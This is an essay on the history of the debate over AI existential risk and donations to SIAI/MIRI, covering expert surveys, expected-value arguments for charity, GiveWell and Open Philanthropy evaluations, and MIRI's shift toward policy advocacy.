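Surveys give a better picture of expert opinion than a list of famous names. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Attendees at the Oxford conference had also given a median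 of 5 percent for AI, although they were asked a different question. In 2010 timtyler could dismiss that figure as the opinion of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, but that objection does not apply to a survey of thousands of ordinary AI researchers.

The researchers' dates were much less stable. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116. The two descriptions are so similar that the gap of almost 70 years must come largely from the wording.

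More recent forecasts are still cautious. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it does so this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are chosen for their excellent prediction records.

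Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but they underestimated it too. This supports XiXiDu's instinct to ask people who knew the field, but it weakens the reassurance that Plaisted and others gave him, because they were calm mainly about the timing. Todd's comparison does not show whether experts also underestimate the danger.

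### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

An expert can accept one part of SIAI's warning without accepting the others. Those who signed the 2023 statement agreed that AI might cause human extinction, but they did not have to believe that a small team might build an AGI that took over within days, or that only a mathematical proof of Friendliness could prevent disaster.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a related point in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). By then Yudkowsky thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and Garfinkel believed many readers gave that view too much weight because Yudkowsky had been early to the subject. Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's older forecasts, which included a 1999 prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. In about 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team might build a superhuman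 AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the debate with Hanson, he was confident that a small project could make a sudden leap without needing huge amounts of computing power.

Yudkowsky objected to being judged on things he had written when he was about 20 and had since rejected. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that many people relied on Yudkowsky too much, but strongly disagreed with Garfinkel's method. He argued that a list of someone's failures is weak evidence without their successes and the records of other forecasters at the time. He thought Garfinkel had left out a large success, since Yudkowsky had taken the risk from AI seriously when most of the field ignored it.

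Both criticisms seem fair. The early forecasts are a good reason to discount Yudkowsky's confidence about dates and about exactly how AI will develop, but a much weaker reason to doubt his general claim that powerful AI could be dangerous. Hanson's record is mixed too. Large companies built the leading systems, as he expected, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain, which he thought would come first.

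## Whether to give money, and what outside evaluators found

XiXiDu did not want to commit everything to one cause. Yudkowsky replied in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* that diversifying was the "diametrically wrong direction" for charity. He said donors should give all their money to the charity where an extra dollar adds the most expected utility, meaning the good the charity would do if its claims are true multiplied by the probability that they are true.

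Suppose a donor has $1,000. A health charity reliably saves one life for every $5,000, so the gift would save 0.2 lives on average. A second charity has a 1 percent chance of being right about a great danger, and if it is right, $1,000 will save 50 lives, so the gift would save 0.5 lives on average. Splitting the money evenly would save 0.35, so the donor saves the most lives on average by giving it all to the second charity. Investors spread their money because losing all of it would hurt them more than doubling it would help, but the fiftieth life saved matters as much as the first.

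Yudkowsky allowed an exception for donors rich enough to use up a charity's best opportunities. If the second $500 did only a quarter as much good as the first, the donor in the example should split the gift. But a $1,000 gift would rarely reduce the value of further donations that much at a charity that spent $500,000 a year.

XiXiDu replied that he understood this. If he had a hundred babies and food for ten, he would feed ten rather than give each a tenth of a meal. A commenter said this was not the reason for Yudkowsky's rule, because tiny meals would save nobody, while the rule applies even when every dollar does some good. XiXiDu doubted whether the babies were "real babies that need food". If they were puppets, he might as well eat the food himself.

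In the example, the health charity is the better choice if the other charity has less than a 0.4 percent chance of being right. XiXiDu complained that nobody had shown him how to tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. Yudkowsky said that the probability estimate should reflect the difficulty of judging, and that avoiding unclear odds for their own sake leads to inconsistent choices. That is good advice, but it leaves open how much a donor should lower the estimate.

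### When the estimate is a guess

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed an alternative to multiplying several rough guesses together and treating the answer like a careful measurement. He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The second is the better bet, despite its lower average.

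Karnofsky's method starts with a prior, which is what the donor believes about the value of a donation before seeing any estimate for it. In his example the prior is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate has a normally distributed error of its own. The adjusted value is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). With this prior, the formula becomes:

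adjusted value = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to 10/101, or about 0.1, while an estimate of 5 with an error of 1 shrinks only to 2.5. The rougher estimate starts out twice as large as the other but ends up about 25 times smaller. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

If the error is as large as the estimate, X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the more extravagant claim is less persuasive. Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. A victim who takes expected values literally has to pay, because the stranger can always threaten more people.

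Karnofsky's adjustment is compatible with Yudkowsky's rule, since a donor can shrink every estimate and then give everything to the best remaining option. The two men could still disagree about how much to shrink the estimates. Karnofsky admitted that there was no obvious prior for a charity, because a donor could compare it with similar charities, with all charities, or with every attempt to do good. The result also depends heavily on the assumption of a bell curve, which implies odds of about 1 in 10²³ that a donation is ten standard deviations better than average. If a few charities are that much better, a donor with rough information will never find them with this method.

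Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticizes adjustments of this kind and also discusses an article by Luke Muehlhauser on a related problem. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimate has probably been overestimated. A donor who compares many causes and picks the one with the largest expected value is therefore likely to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased on average.

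In August 2010, Karnofsky had discussed a similar question with the philosopher Nick Beckstead in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Beckstead pointed out that a voter in a swing state might have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody thinks voting is like paying a mugger. The same chance of lowering existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the expected risk by 1 in a billion, equivalent to saving about seven of the people then alive.

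Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. He objected to SIAI because he had no idea how likely it was to succeed, except that the chance seemed very low.

### A supporter and a critic

Rain, who had paid more than 3 percent of SIAI's costs that year, thought it "very likely SIAI will fail in their mission in every way". Rain gave anyway, after ruling out every alternative, and offered to switch if someone found a better one. Rain thought donations helped unfriendly AI a little, but expected them to help Friendly AI more. XiXiDu agreed that SIAI was the only charity working on the risk, but thought this was a reason to create competitors.

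Rain's position fits Yudkowsky's rule, under which a long shot can be the best choice. But being the only charity in a field is not enough reason to fund it, because a charity can also do harm. Jonah Sinick, a mathematics graduate student who posted as multifoliaterose, thought SIAI was doing harm.

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick argued that when someone who warns about existential risk makes an unbelievable claim, listeners become less willing to think about the risk at all. His main example was Yudkowsky's remark that he knew of nobody else who could take over his project if a meteorite killed him. Listeners could not check this, even if it was true. Most people Sinick had met in graduate school who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible.

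Sinick concluded that giving to SIAI probably increased the danger. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell SIAI that they would give it once the staff became more careful about such claims. Carl Shulman agreed that SIAI had done some damage of this kind, but thought its overall effect on the subject's reputation was positive. Sinick's evidence came mostly from his own acquaintances, so it could not show whether he or Shulman was right.

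He also thought SIAI was not transparent enough and wanted its staff to answer critics as fully as GiveWell's did. A defender replied that a tuberculosis charity can count the cases it prevents, while SIAI could not measure how much safer its research had made the world.

In February 2014, Sinick added a note to his essay. He still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but said that he had based them on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture of SIAI" and that they mattered less than he had believed. He also said the criticisms did not apply to MIRI at the time of the note.

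### GiveWell's verdict

XiXiDu had complained that no third party was examining SIAI. Karnofsky began examining it in February 2011, when he interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. They told him that SIAI had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky asked whether SIAI could do substantially more with substantially more money. They said they had no immediate plans for the extra money, although a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year.

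This answer matters for Yudkowsky's rule, which is about the value of an extra dollar, because a charity can be right about the world's most important problem and still have little use for another $1,000.

Karnofsky agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that SIAI had the right team or approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognize, such as patents, publications or commercially useful software. SIAI staff replied that publishing general advances in AI could help someone build an unfriendly one. They also mentioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who became a donor after spending several days looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and finding none. Both sides rejected the argument that even a minuscule chance of success would justify a donation.

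In May 2012, Karnofsky published a much longer critique on LessWrong. He made three main objections to SIAI's argument:

- Even an AI with a carefully checked "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous, because a small mistake in the goal or in the proof could be fatal. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent.
- SIAI ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps calculates a route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought advanced AI could work in the same way and would be much safer than a system that acted on its own conclusions.
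- SIAI's scenario was too specific. Karnofsky gave more than a 90 percent chance that its idea of Friendliness would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He was just as critical of the organization. He saw no good evidence for its supporters' belief that they were unusually rational, and thought the staff spent too little time on AI research. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him. He concluded that withholding money would probably help SIAI's mission more than giving it, and that donors who cared about existential risk could put money aside in a fund until a better organization appeared.

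Muehlhauser argued in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that AI was probably the most important existential risk and that SIAI could reduce it in many ways more efficiently than other groups could. One reader answered that this was an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky argued in a separate reply about tool AI that people can easily judge a driving route but could not check a superhuman plan for something much more complicated.

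Karnofsky's distinction was useful, but it depended on people choosing to keep AI as a tool. He considered that they might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but thought that people who did so would ignore Friendliness research anyway. This is a reason to doubt that SIAI's research would help, but it does not reduce the danger.

SIAI did change. Karnofsky had already welcomed its new strategic plan and monthly updates. SIAI helped set up the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organization that took over the rationality training, and in 2013 it made technical research its main activity. When a LessWrong user praised Muehlhauser in 2014 as a highly competent chief executive, Muehlhauser objected that he had made many mistakes and was still learning.

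### Outside reviews of MIRI's research

The most thorough examination came in 2016 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker Karnofsky ran. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four were about how a computer should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it does not have time to prove, and one about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

Beckstead led Open Philanthropy's investigation, with help from four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano. Another staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research program. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and published the reviews of finished work without the reviewers' names.

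The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but one paper impressed its outside reviewer. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

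MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. That may have been true, but it left outsiders with no practical way to tell good research from bad. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems the longest, was the most optimistic.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000, as much as SIAI's whole budget for 2010. It was unsure of its assessment and wanted to credit MIRI for describing the problem of giving AI the right goals long before most people took it seriously. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, a complaint Sinick had made six years earlier.

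The next grant came sooner than planned. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of one of the five results. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical overall, but now saw "a nontrivial chance" that the research would be extremely valuable. This reasoning is close to Yudkowsky's case for backing a long shot, but it also draws on a qualified outsider's opinion.

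Open Philanthropy gave another $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected these two grants to cover about 60 percent of its budget for 2020 and 2021. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

This was much of the scrutiny XiXiDu had wanted, but the academics judged the quality of MIRI's mathematics, and nobody asked them whether AI was likely to destroy humanity. In addition, some of the other people involved had close ties to MIRI. Christiano had collaborated with its researchers, and Muehlhauser later worked for Open Philanthropy.

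By 2016 Karnofsky and his colleagues considered AI risk "an outstanding cause". He had never dismissed the danger, and in 2010 he had called it a shame that many people laughed it off. But he had changed his mind about how much good donors could do about it.

### XiXiDu ends the dispute

XiXiDu had meanwhile become one of SIAI's most persistent critics. In August 2012, he updated the end of his original essay with a link to an index of his critical posts. By 2014 he wanted to stop, and in *Breaking the vicious cycle* he offered to put a MIRI statement of any length at the top of any of his blog posts.

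Muehlhauser said he mostly wished the criticism were more consistently constructive. He thought it mixed fair points with straw men and embarrassing things Yudkowsky had written as a teenager. Another commenter said XiXiDu's collection of quotations had made it harder to cite Yudkowsky in a doctoral thesis.

Yudkowsky wanted XiXiDu either to withdraw from the subject completely or to post a statement calling Yudkowsky decent and honest and expressing regret for quoting him selectively. XiXiDu removed many posts and put a version of the statement on his website. He also promised to stop adding negative comments to discussions of MIRI, though he would still link to professional critiques. He apologized for how he had treated Yudkowsky but did not say that his 2010 questions had been answered.

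### MIRI's turn to politics

In 2010 Yudkowsky hoped to spend the rest of his career on Friendly AI research, but *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and was encouraged that policymakers had begun to discuss extinction. A commenter asked how confident MIRI was that an organization built for foundational research could succeed in politics.

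In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as head of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book claims that the leading AI companies will end life on Earth if they build AI smarter than humans at everything.

In November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposed a treaty to stop dangerous advances until AI development can continue without catastrophic risks. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

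Donations to SIAI in 2010 helped pay for research that might one day make a superhuman AI safe, while donations to MIRI today mainly support a campaign to stop anyone from building one. The value of a donation therefore now depends more on whether MIRI can influence governments than on its mathematics.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis, and listed recent media appearances by MIRI's leaders. It also reported that MIRI's governance team would present six papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's most influential conferences.
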